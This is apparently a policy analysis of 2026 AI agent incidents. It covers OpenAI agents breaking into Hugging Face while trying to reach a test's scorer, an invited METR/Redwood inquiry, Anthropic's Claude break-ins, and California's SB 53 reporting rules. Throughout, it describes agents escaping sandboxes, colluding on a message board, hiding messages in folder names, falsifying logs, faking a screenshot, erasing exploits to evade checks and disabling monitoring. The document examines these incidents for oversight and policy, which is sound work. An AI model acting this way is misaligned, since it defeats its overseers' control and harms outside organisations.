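The last figure is weak evidence of safety, because most of those transcripts come from work in which a break-in of this kind was never likely. Some are logs of subagents, so one run may account for several transcripts. The January incident can't be added to the other three in the first row because it came from a batch outside the 141,006.

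The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which the model actually had internet access and was looking for something to attack. If there were a hypothetical 1,000 such runs, six break-ins would be a rate of one in 167, and the overall rate would be low mainly because most sandboxes were closed. A developer deciding how much to spend on a second barrier needs the rate for these runs, because it indicates how often models break in when the first barrier fails.

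Comparing companies would require them to agree on which events count and how serious an event must be. They would also need to report how long their runs lasted, because a ten-minute test offers far less opportunity for an incident than Anthropic's seven break-in runs, which each took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. The models would need similar safeguards, and Anthropic's ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in its products.

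Each company would also have to measure what share of incidents its search finds. It could, for example, hide invented break-ins among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. If it finds half of them, and they are as hard to spot as real ones, the true number of incidents is probably about twice the number reported.

Without agreed rules, a comparison between developers can depend on what is counted. The Hugging Face attack was one incident, compared with three in Anthropic's July report, which makes OpenAI look better. But about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack, compared with six runs at Anthropic, so OpenAI looks more than a hundred times worse if agents and runs are counted instead. Neither comparison accounts for how many tests each company ran or how thoroughly it searched the logs.

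## What invited investigators were allowed to see

Outsiders can judge how thoroughly a company has searched its logs only if they can read the logs themselves. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research read its logs. OpenAI decided which records they saw and which questions the inquiry would cover.

### Six days at OpenAI

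OpenAI and the investigators agreed the terms on 29 July, eight days after the company disclosed its role in the attack. They planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice in August. They spent six days on site and spoke in some depth to nine of its researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the material. Wijk and colleagues valued this use at about $400,000.

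The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. During the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts that its staff had selected, and then about 200 more. The investigators later took a random sample of messages from the agents' board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They could find the transcripts for only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check more thoroughly and estimated that its selection covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then ran a simple text search for agents that had used the main board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

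With this larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that had posted them and another six to a likely author, leaving one unexplained. A sample of 100 can't rule out that the agents that posted about 5% of messages were missing, but it is good evidence that OpenAI had not left out a large group of agents. Other inquiries could use the same method of checking transcripts against a separate record, which here was more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. But OpenAI had also supplied that record, so the check would not reveal anything missing from both.

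### Questions outside the agreement

The agreement listed seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym had contributed. The investigators concluded that it had, largely because an estimated 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into by the required method. This finding suits OpenAI because it places some of the blame on the test, but it is also useful to other developers who run ExploitGym.

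OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The inquiry did not cover the May message board, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's research systems, or the company's safeguards, planned remedies and own investigation. The investigators therefore could not examine why staff let the evaluation continue after the 27 June alert, or why the company resumed testing on 7 July. Those decisions matter most to the case for reporting near misses, and the public evidence about them still comes mainly from OpenAI and its employees.

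The investigators also could not run the research prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said its own researchers could not use it either. These were reasonable precautions with a dangerous model, but they ruled out testing whether the agents would have done something worse in slightly different conditions.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the prototype, and allowed only 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version contained more than 100. Much of the published reasoning is therefore paraphrased. According to Wijk and colleagues, the report notes every redaction that was important to their conclusions.

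### What the agents wanted

The inquiry's most important correction to OpenAI's first account was that the agents had been after the scorer more than the solutions. To reach this conclusion, the investigators had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, and label every motive it found. The most common labels were:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
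|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |

When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60% of them and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. OpenAI's first explanation may have been right about a sizeable minority of the agents, though the two motives were often hard to separate. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. Before the attack, the agents could already generate the correct answer to any task, which is stronger evidence because it does not depend on how a model labelled their reasoning.

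The transcripts also helped explain why agents took risks that could not improve their own scores. The agents expected the scorer to fail any agent whose transcript showed that it had seen the answer too early, and they called such an agent "poisoned". A poisoned agent already expected to fail, so others recruited it for experiments that might ruin its own task but would give the rest useful information. Some agents hesitated and then agreed.

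If agents can communicate, one agent may accept failing its own task to help hundreds of others. This makes it much less safe to design safeguards on the assumption that an agent will avoid anything likely to make it fail.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Ethical objections occasionally changed what they did. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, another objected that this was social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. But the agent that objected had found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others to use.

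No agent tried to tell a human what was happening. A search of the transcripts found between three and six that had considered it, and some decided that reporting was not their task or that they had no means of doing it. Developers could test, with few resources, whether a simple reporting channel would change this. The agents' reports would also give staff another record of near misses.

### Transcripts as evidence

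Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They checked what they could, but some of its mistakes went unnoticed for a while. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

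GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught a lie. This is a particular problem for their finding that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about hiding from people, because a model biased in the agents' favour could easily have reached such a reassuring conclusion by mistake. A second analysis by another company's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor's model to read its transcripts.

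Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, so investigators can't assume a log is complete and accurate if the agent it describes could interfere with it. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications but could not rule out subtler ones. Developers can make logs more reliable by keeping separate records, for example of network traffic, on systems that agents can't reach. Investigators could then check the transcripts against those records, much as Wijk and colleagues checked the transcripts against the board.

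### Was the inquiry independent?

Critics argue that an inquiry on these terms is not really independent. OpenAI chose the investigators, agreed which questions they could answer and had the right to redact their report. The investigators changed the report's emphasis and tone in places in response to OpenAI's feedback. OpenAI will also decide whether to invite them after the next incident. An airline cannot set such terms for an official crash investigation.

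METR accepts part of this criticism. Its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They admitted that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions, and point out that OpenAI was forthcoming with its answers and shared more data when they asked. They think companies need some encouragement to share this kind of information voluntarily.

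The admission is honest, but readers cannot tell which passages it applies to. The findings suggest that OpenAI did not dictate the conclusions, since they contradict its first public explanation and describe its agents' conduct in unflattering detail. The limits on what the investigators could ask were more serious. The agreement excluded most of the evidence, so even fully independent investigators could not have reported on the warnings of May and June in any depth.

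An invitation can also lead a company to search its own records more carefully. METR's request for material led Anthropic to find the fourth of its break-ins.

### The 44 incidents in the Frontier Risk Report

METR had already done a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, assessed whether AI agents inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they operate without permission in pursuit of their own goals. METR tested the companies' internal models, reviewed non-public evidence and surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI tools, according to Backlist's repost of its announcement, *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

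The report documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping from sandboxes, gaining extra permissions, fabricating results and covering up evidence (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). One agent designed an exploit that would erase itself after running, so that a check for altered files would not find it, and another produced a fake screenshot (Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*).

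METR rated incidents on two scales, explained in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). "Overreach" measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond its user's limits, and "deceptiveness" measures what it did to avoid detection. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox and says so has exposed a weak barrier, which engineers can repair. If an agent invents a test result and hides the evidence, the developer also has to find out how many other results it can't trust.

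A count of 44 shows that the problem was not confined to one company, but not how often agents misbehave. The report gives a more informative figure for the hardest evaluation tasks, where 16% of successful runs involved cheating. Those tests are very difficult, and the rate in ordinary office work may be much lower.

METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but were still too poor at important steps to do serious damage that way. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes the work of David Rein, who looked for weaknesses inside Anthropic that a model could exploit. He found overly broad permissions, cloud jobs that ran outside the monitoring system, and monitors that models could easily trick. A company that recorded only incidents would have had no entry for these hazards until an agent exploited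 one.

Each company received a private report and decided which non-public evidence METR could publish, but none had editorial control over the public version. METR said that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Other developers cannot read the private reports, which may contain the details they would need to fix similar weaknesses.

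METR could also miss an event that the company had not discovered. In the January case, a Claude model broke into another organisation's system before METR's assessment began, but Anthropic did not find out until August. Anthropic's staff could not have told METR about the break-in in February and March, however candid they were. METR would have had to search Anthropic's stored transcripts itself to discover it.

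### METR's proposal for future investigations

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents. According to The Decoder, the proposal would have developers systematically log cases in which agents acted clearly against the intentions of their developers or users. The most serious cases would receive a deeper investigation, which independent researchers would lead or at least review in depth.

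The investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded with each other. They would also test whether the agents would have gone further in different circumstances. In the root-cause analysis, they would then examine whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause.

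METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. The OpenAI inquiry was a narrower investigation.

| What METR proposed | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to recreate the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
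| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreement |
| Retraining without some of the data, to see whether the behaviour changes | Not part of the inquiry |
| Judging whether the remedy will work | Outside the agreement |

The largest gap was that investigators had no access to training data. OpenAI searched its own training transcripts and found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for using methods nobody intended, so this kind of search is feasible, but outsiders have not checked the results. Retraining a model without the faulty tasks would give better evidence of what caused the behaviour, though it could be very expensive for a large model.

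For near misses, logging may be more valuable than investigation. Under METR's plan, only the most serious incidents would lead to an inquiry, and OpenAI's staff did not consider the port sweep of 27 June serious. They would probably have logged it as a minor event. But if the same log had also contained the message board that another team saw in May, someone reviewing both entries could have noticed the connection. This would work only if developers logged minor events in enough detail and gave someone the job of comparing them.

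The proposal also leaves open what happens if a developer refuses to cooperate. On 30 September, METR's president, Painter (2026), discussed the Hugging Face attack, patterns across the industry and how to anticipate future incidents in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*. A day earlier, Toh (2026) had argued in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* that the government itself must evaluate the systemic failures, with a view to regulation. A congressional committee can demand documents without an invitation, but it would need technical help to understand a thousand agent transcripts.

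### Longer stays and better terms

Some of the terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Evaluators would instead see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

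Anthropic loosened its control over what METR could publish between two METR reviews of its August risk report. For the earlier one, Anthropic could redact any part or veto publication, although it made no redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) also relied only on the company's internal report. By November, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the missing material mattered.

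That November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it publicly disagreed with Anthropic, whose cooperation it needs, by saying it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated AI research.

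Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, has doubts about relying on evaluators' verdicts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in her own name, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk and researchers have no settled way to test them. Under these conditions an audit is a judgement that readers can't check, and she wants more of the evidence to be public. Other developers also have a practical need for evidence about incidents. To repair their own sandboxes, they need to know how the agents got out of OpenAI's, not just that METR thought it was weak.

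Evaluators who stay at a company could at least notice problems earlier. If a METR team had been at OpenAI in May with access to the package store, it might have noticed the message board while the agents were still in training. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments of how developers monitor their agents, what permissions the agents have and how well aligned the models are. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least once a quarter and have clear procedures for escalating urgent problems. Those procedures would need to specify whom evaluators can tell outside the company, because a quarterly report on events in May might not have appeared until after the attack in July.

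## California's SB 53: what must be reported and what stays inside

Evaluators such as METR can see a developer's records only with the developer's permission, while a reporting law applies without it. California was the first US state to pass such a law for frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The law was in force during the Hugging Face attack and the two months of warnings before it, but California's officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack.

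SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The reporting duty applies whether or not the company has released the model, so it covers a large enough research prototype. However, the Legislature's findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's "post-deployment impacts", and the act's definition of a reportable event suits that purpose better than it suits accidents in training and testing.

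### The four kinds of critical safety incident

| Kind | What must have happened | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk becomes a real event | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to property |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
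| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" | None |

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to harm on the scale given in the table. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

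Under SB 53's weights clause, a developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft leads to someone's death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights, it would have the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer would have lost its most valuable secret, but neither would by itself require a report. A resulting death or injury might come years later, and investigators might never trace it back to the theft.

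The act's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, under which tampering with or stealing the weights counts even if the only resulting harm is damage to or loss of property. That definition only helps determine which employees are protected and does not expand what the developer must report.

The act does not define "loss of control". An agent that leaves its sandbox and breaks into another company would probably qualify, but only if somebody then died or was injured. The deception clause is therefore the only one that can cover a near miss, and it applies only if the model has deceived its developer. An agent that escapes openly and almost causes a disaster fits none of the four descriptions.

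### What a report contains and when it is due

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, which could be a police force instead of Cal OES.

The 24-hour rule gives less warning than it appears to, because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. Stolen weights or a loss of control qualify only if someone has already died or been injured. The rule could produce a warning before the first casualty only under the deception clause, or when a catastrophe has so far damaged only property.

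The report can be brief. Cal OES must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event was associated with internal use. The act does not require transcripts, a root-cause analysis or the name of the model. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but the act gives it no express power to demand logs or interview staff.

A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. OpenAI's first public account of the Hugging Face attack, written after one day of investigation, misidentified the agents' main motive. If OpenAI had sent the same account to Cal OES, the reporting rules would not have required it to send a correction, although the act separately prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

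Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the act sets no penalty for them.

SB 53 exempts reports from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors cannot obtain them by asking the state. It also tells officials to consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before passing a report on. But it contains no safe harbour to stop the attorney general from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026.

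### The public cases, clause by clause

The publicly known cases are a reasonable test of the act's definition, which would have covered very few of them. The table applies the definition as if the act had already been in force in 2023.

| Event | Required harm | Model deceives its developer | Report required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 break-in at OpenAI | None known | No, the intruder was a person | No |
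| Reward error in the training of Claude models | None known | No, the error was Anthropic's | No |
| OpenAI agents' message board, May 2026 | None known | Little sign of it, since the notes were in plain view | No |
| Port sweep at OpenAI, 27 June | None known | Unclear | Probably not |
| Takeover of OpenAI's package store, found on 5 July | None known | Possibly, through unauthorised administrator accounts | Doubtful |
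| Attack on Hugging Face, July | None known | Probably | The state says no |
| Three break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic reported in July | None known | No, the models deceived and attacked outsiders | No |

The 2023 intruder took discussions of model design, which SB 53 does not mention, so the executives who decided not to announce the break-in could lawfully make the same decision today. They could do so even if the intruder had taken the model weights, as long as nobody died or was injured as a result.

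Training accidents are outside the definition because the developer makes the mistake, not the model. If a user had been injured after following advice from the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI would have had to report the injury only if it counted as resulting from loss of control. It probably would not have, since OpenAI could still change the model and did so within days.

A more serious weakness is that SB 53 requires developers to report deception by a model once somebody has discovered it, but not a training error that could both cause and hide that deception. An error like the reward error at Anthropic could teach a model to hide its bad intentions, which would make its deception harder for the developer to notice.

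Anthropic's three break-ins did damage to other organisations, but far less than $1 billion. Claude Mythos 5 also deceived people with the malicious package it published, but they were outside Anthropic, and the deception clause covers only deception of the developer.

METR's Frontier Risk Report contains some closer matches, such as the faked screenshot, because the people the agents misled may well have been the developer's own staff. To be reportable, such a case would still have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could reasonably cite METR's conclusion that the models could not yet do serious damage as grounds for not reporting any of these cases.

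### Did the Hugging Face attack fall below the threshold?

California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Politico also reported that it fell outside the existing rules on disclosure and enforcement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state is clearly right about the three kinds of incident that require harm, since no published account mentions an injury or damage anywhere near $1 billion. It is much less clear whether the deception clause covers the attack.

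The first condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July the agents hid messages in folder names, and some falsified parts of the transcripts, which is clearly deception.

OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, not the company, and the METR and Redwood inquiry gives that reply some support. However, the clause is about getting around the developer's "controls or monitoring", most of which are software, so it would cover little if deceiving software did not count.

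The clause also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The attack began in an evaluation, but OpenAI was not using ExploitGym to test whether agents would falsify records or hide messages, so on the most natural reading this exception does not apply. A broader reading that exempts almost anything that happens in a hacking test would exclude many of the most worrying events of 2026.

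The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to judge. The agents carried out a cyberattack and escaped their developer's control without human oversight, and the act lists both among the routes to catastrophe. Agents that could do this to a technology company could perhaps do it to a hospital or a bank.

However, these agents were trying to cheat on a test, and they took code and some private data from a company that hosts AI models. An official would have to infer what similar agents might do elsewhere to conclude that they demonstrated an increased risk of more than 50 casualties or of $1 billion in damage. The act does not specify how much evidence this requires, or what level of risk the increase is measured against.

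The attack probably met the conditions about deception, so the state's position depends on the condition about catastrophic risk. A reasonable official could decide either way. That makes it a poor test for a company to apply to itself, because the company holds the transcripts and has an interest in the answer. California could form its own view in July only because the attack had become public. If OpenAI had decided that an event nobody outside the company knew about was below the threshold, officials would have had no report to question.

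The attorney general's lawsuit is in tension with the state's position. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI of developing models that conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors about it, which is close to the conduct described in the deception clause. But the complaint concerns OpenAI's models in general, and a court can find that a company misled the public without finding that a particular attack was reportable.

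The complaint also refers to OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This may fit the clause better than the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were in ordinary use and not in a test. But an agent that switches off a monitor without disguising what it has done may not have used a "deceptive technique", so a developer could lose its ability to watch an agent without having to report it under SB 53.

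### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 also gives Cal OES some information about events that never become critical safety incidents. Each large frontier developer must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer notifies Cal OES of another reasonable schedule. They are confidential, and Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

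This duty is valuable in principle, but the act does not specify what the summary must contain. A developer could write that it had assessed the risk, found it low and would reassess it next quarter. It would not have to mention how many agents had tried to leave their sandboxes, or how many alerts staff had closed.

The act does not define "internal use" either. The term plainly covers an employee having an unreleased model write code. It is less clear whether it covers an agent in training, where the message board began, or in an evaluation, where the attack on Hugging Face began. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, which suggests it did not think the existing duties clearly applied to them.

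If OpenAI had sent Cal OES a summary at the end of June 2026, a few days after the port sweep, the summary might have relied on the on-call staff's assessment. In that case, it would probably have reported accurately what the staff believed but would not have helped Cal OES.

Including a few standard figures in the summaries would make it harder for developers to fill them with reassurance. The topics GovAI proposes for its embedded assessments would be a sensible start. Developers could also report how many times agents tried to leave a sandbox, communicate without permission or interfere with monitoring, and what staff did about it.

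Those counts would also provide the missing context for the 27 June alert. Cal OES could tell from quarterly figures whether such events were becoming more common, even if none was serious, as long as it also knew how closely each developer had looked for them.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They choose most of its content. An analysis for a California Assembly committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. But failing to follow the framework can bring the same $1 million penalty as failing to report an incident, so a company that promised in its framework to escalate every sandbox escape would have a legal duty to do so.

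Because the frameworks are public, outsiders can compare them with what a developer does. In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, argued that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 with its latest releases, because it had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish on dangers such as loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Midas Project could not have checked the confidential summaries in the same way, because it would not have known what OpenAI had told Cal OES, or whether OpenAI had sent anything.

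### What Cal OES, other developers and the public learn

| | Critical safety incident | Risk from internal use | Other near misses and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | A brief report within 15 days | A confidential summary, normally every three months | Nothing, unless someone volunteers it |
| Other developers | Anonymised totals once a year | The developer's published framework | What the developer chooses to disclose |
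| The public | Anonymised totals once a year | The developer's published framework | What the developer chooses to disclose, or others discover |

From 2027, Cal OES must write an annual report for the Legislature and the governor with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

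An annual total will be hard to interpret, especially if it is zero. Zero could mean that models behaved well, that developers read the definition narrowly, or that they did not look for deception. A total of two or three could be almost as uninformative, because Cal OES may have to remove the useful details to avoid identifying one of a handful of companies.

The public does not know whether any developer has filed a critical safety incident report. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the confidential portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, but gives no count of either. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests, so the first annual report may be the earliest reliable evidence that anyone has used the portal.

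Other developers learn no more than the public does, even though they could do the most with the information. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and suitable state agencies, but the act does not mention other AI companies. OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own logs, which a confidential report to Cal OES would not have done.

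The act does not require a developer to notify the victim either, so Anthropic had no duty under it to contact the organisations that Claude broke into.

Members of the public can use the same portal. In principle, Hugging Face could have reported the attack on 16 July, and the administrator of the German wiki could have reported the agents filling it with messages. But the portal is for critical safety incidents, which an outsider would struggle to identify without the developer's logs. Cal OES can also choose whether to review reports from the public.

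Employees are well placed to notice problems. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if those staff report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. California's general whistleblower law protects other staff.

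Large developers must also offer these staff an anonymous internal channel, give them monthly updates on any complaint and share the complaints with directors and officers every quarter. These rules might have helped the OpenAI employees who warned executives that monitoring of the newest models was poor, if their jobs qualified. They would have helped an engineer who had seen only a few odd notes in a package store in May less, because the engineer would have had no reason to think of catastrophe and no breach of the act to report.

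### What the rejected bill would have covered

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Pho reports that Wiener considers the Hugging Face attack evidence that the veto was a mistake.

SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits, build a way to shut down their models and face clearer liability for harm, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). Newsom objected that it could hold back innovation at large companies, but he also wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public. Under the reporting rules he signed a year later, three of the four kinds of reportable incident still require death, injury or catastrophe to have occurred.

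On reporting, Wiener's criticism is well founded. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident". That term included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, and a critical failure of the developer's controls. The event had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties, but nobody had to be hurt and the model did not have to deceive anyone.

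The Hugging Face attack would have fitted SB 1047's description much better than it fits SB 53's. OpenAI's loss of control over its package store on 5 July might have fitted too. OpenAI could still have argued that neither event increased the risk of mass casualties, but it would have had less room to argue than under SB 53. It is also impossible to know whether SB 1047's audits would have found the weak sandbox.

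New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 with nearly the same list of incidents as SB 1047, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's before she signed it that December. New York kept the 72-hour deadline, so its officials should learn about a reportable incident up to 12 days sooner than California's, though the shorter deadline doesn't reveal events that fall outside the reporting requirement. Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with those of California and New York.

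### OpenAI's proposal to strengthen the law

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the attack, the company became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen the law. It wanted the framework to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

According to Constantin, developers would have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents while still training or evaluating them. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from bypassing a company's internal controls.

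OpenAI's definition would be an improvement. It covers the attack on Hugging Face without requiring anyone to prove deception or a risk of mass casualties, and it covers at least the two Anthropic cases in which Claude got into other organisations' databases. The word "could" might also bring in some near misses, such as an attack that another company's defences stopped.

The definition fits the warnings before the attack much less well because it depends on a third party. The port sweep took place on OpenAI's own network, and the package store that the agents took over also belonged to OpenAI, so neither event clearly threatened another company's confidential information at the time. In May, agents used strangers' tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. That comes closer to meeting the definition, but it is unclear whether the agents compromised anything confidential.

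OpenAI's proposed definition would therefore have covered the accident, but probably not the precursors that OpenAI later said it should have responded to sooner. Its proposal on internal controls would address some of the same weaknesses by requiring better security, but it would not require developers to tell anyone when that security fails.

### California's plans for wider reporting

Newsom moved towards Wiener's position on 18 September, when he ordered two state bodies, the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES, to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The changes he wanted included expanding reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the recent attacks. That would address the weakness in the current clause, which covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone.

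On 10 November the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a report on how California should implement SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and 12 co-authors, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks before governments decide on further rules. The report recommends that California ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents" reaches the government, and treats how to sort that information as one of the state's most important early choices.

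By that standard, SB 53's definition has performed badly so far. In the law's first year, AI agents broke into several organisations, and most of the public evidence came from developers' voluntary disclosures, invited investigators, journalists and outside researchers. The Carnegie report's concern with sorting is also justified, because if California widens the definition, Cal OES will need people who can tell an unusual port sweep from a routine one. One of the report's co-authors has since joined Cal OES, and another has joined Anthropic.

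California published recommendations on 18 November, after consulting four outside experts. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) lists many of them. The recommendations would expand incident reporting, cut the normal deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would give the state at least one figure on internal use.

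With the shorter deadline, a report could have arrived much sooner. The table assumes that each discovery was reportable, but under the present definition it probably was not.

| What OpenAI's staff discovered | Due under the 15-day rule | Due under a 48-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| The message board, about 26 May | 10 June | 28 May |
| The port sweep, 27 June | 12 July | 29 June |
| The takeover of the package store, 5 July | 20 July | 7 July |
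| The link to Hugging Face, 20 July | 4 August | 22 July |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Under the 15-day rule, a report on the port sweep could lawfully have arrived during the attack, and a report on the takeover could have arrived a week after the attack. Under a 48-hour rule, both reports would have been due before the attack began, though the takeover report would have been due on the day OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations.

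A reporting deadline does not ensure that staff recognise what they have found. The people who handled the port sweep thought they understood it, and a 48-hour limit would have given them less time to connect it with the message board that others had seen in May.

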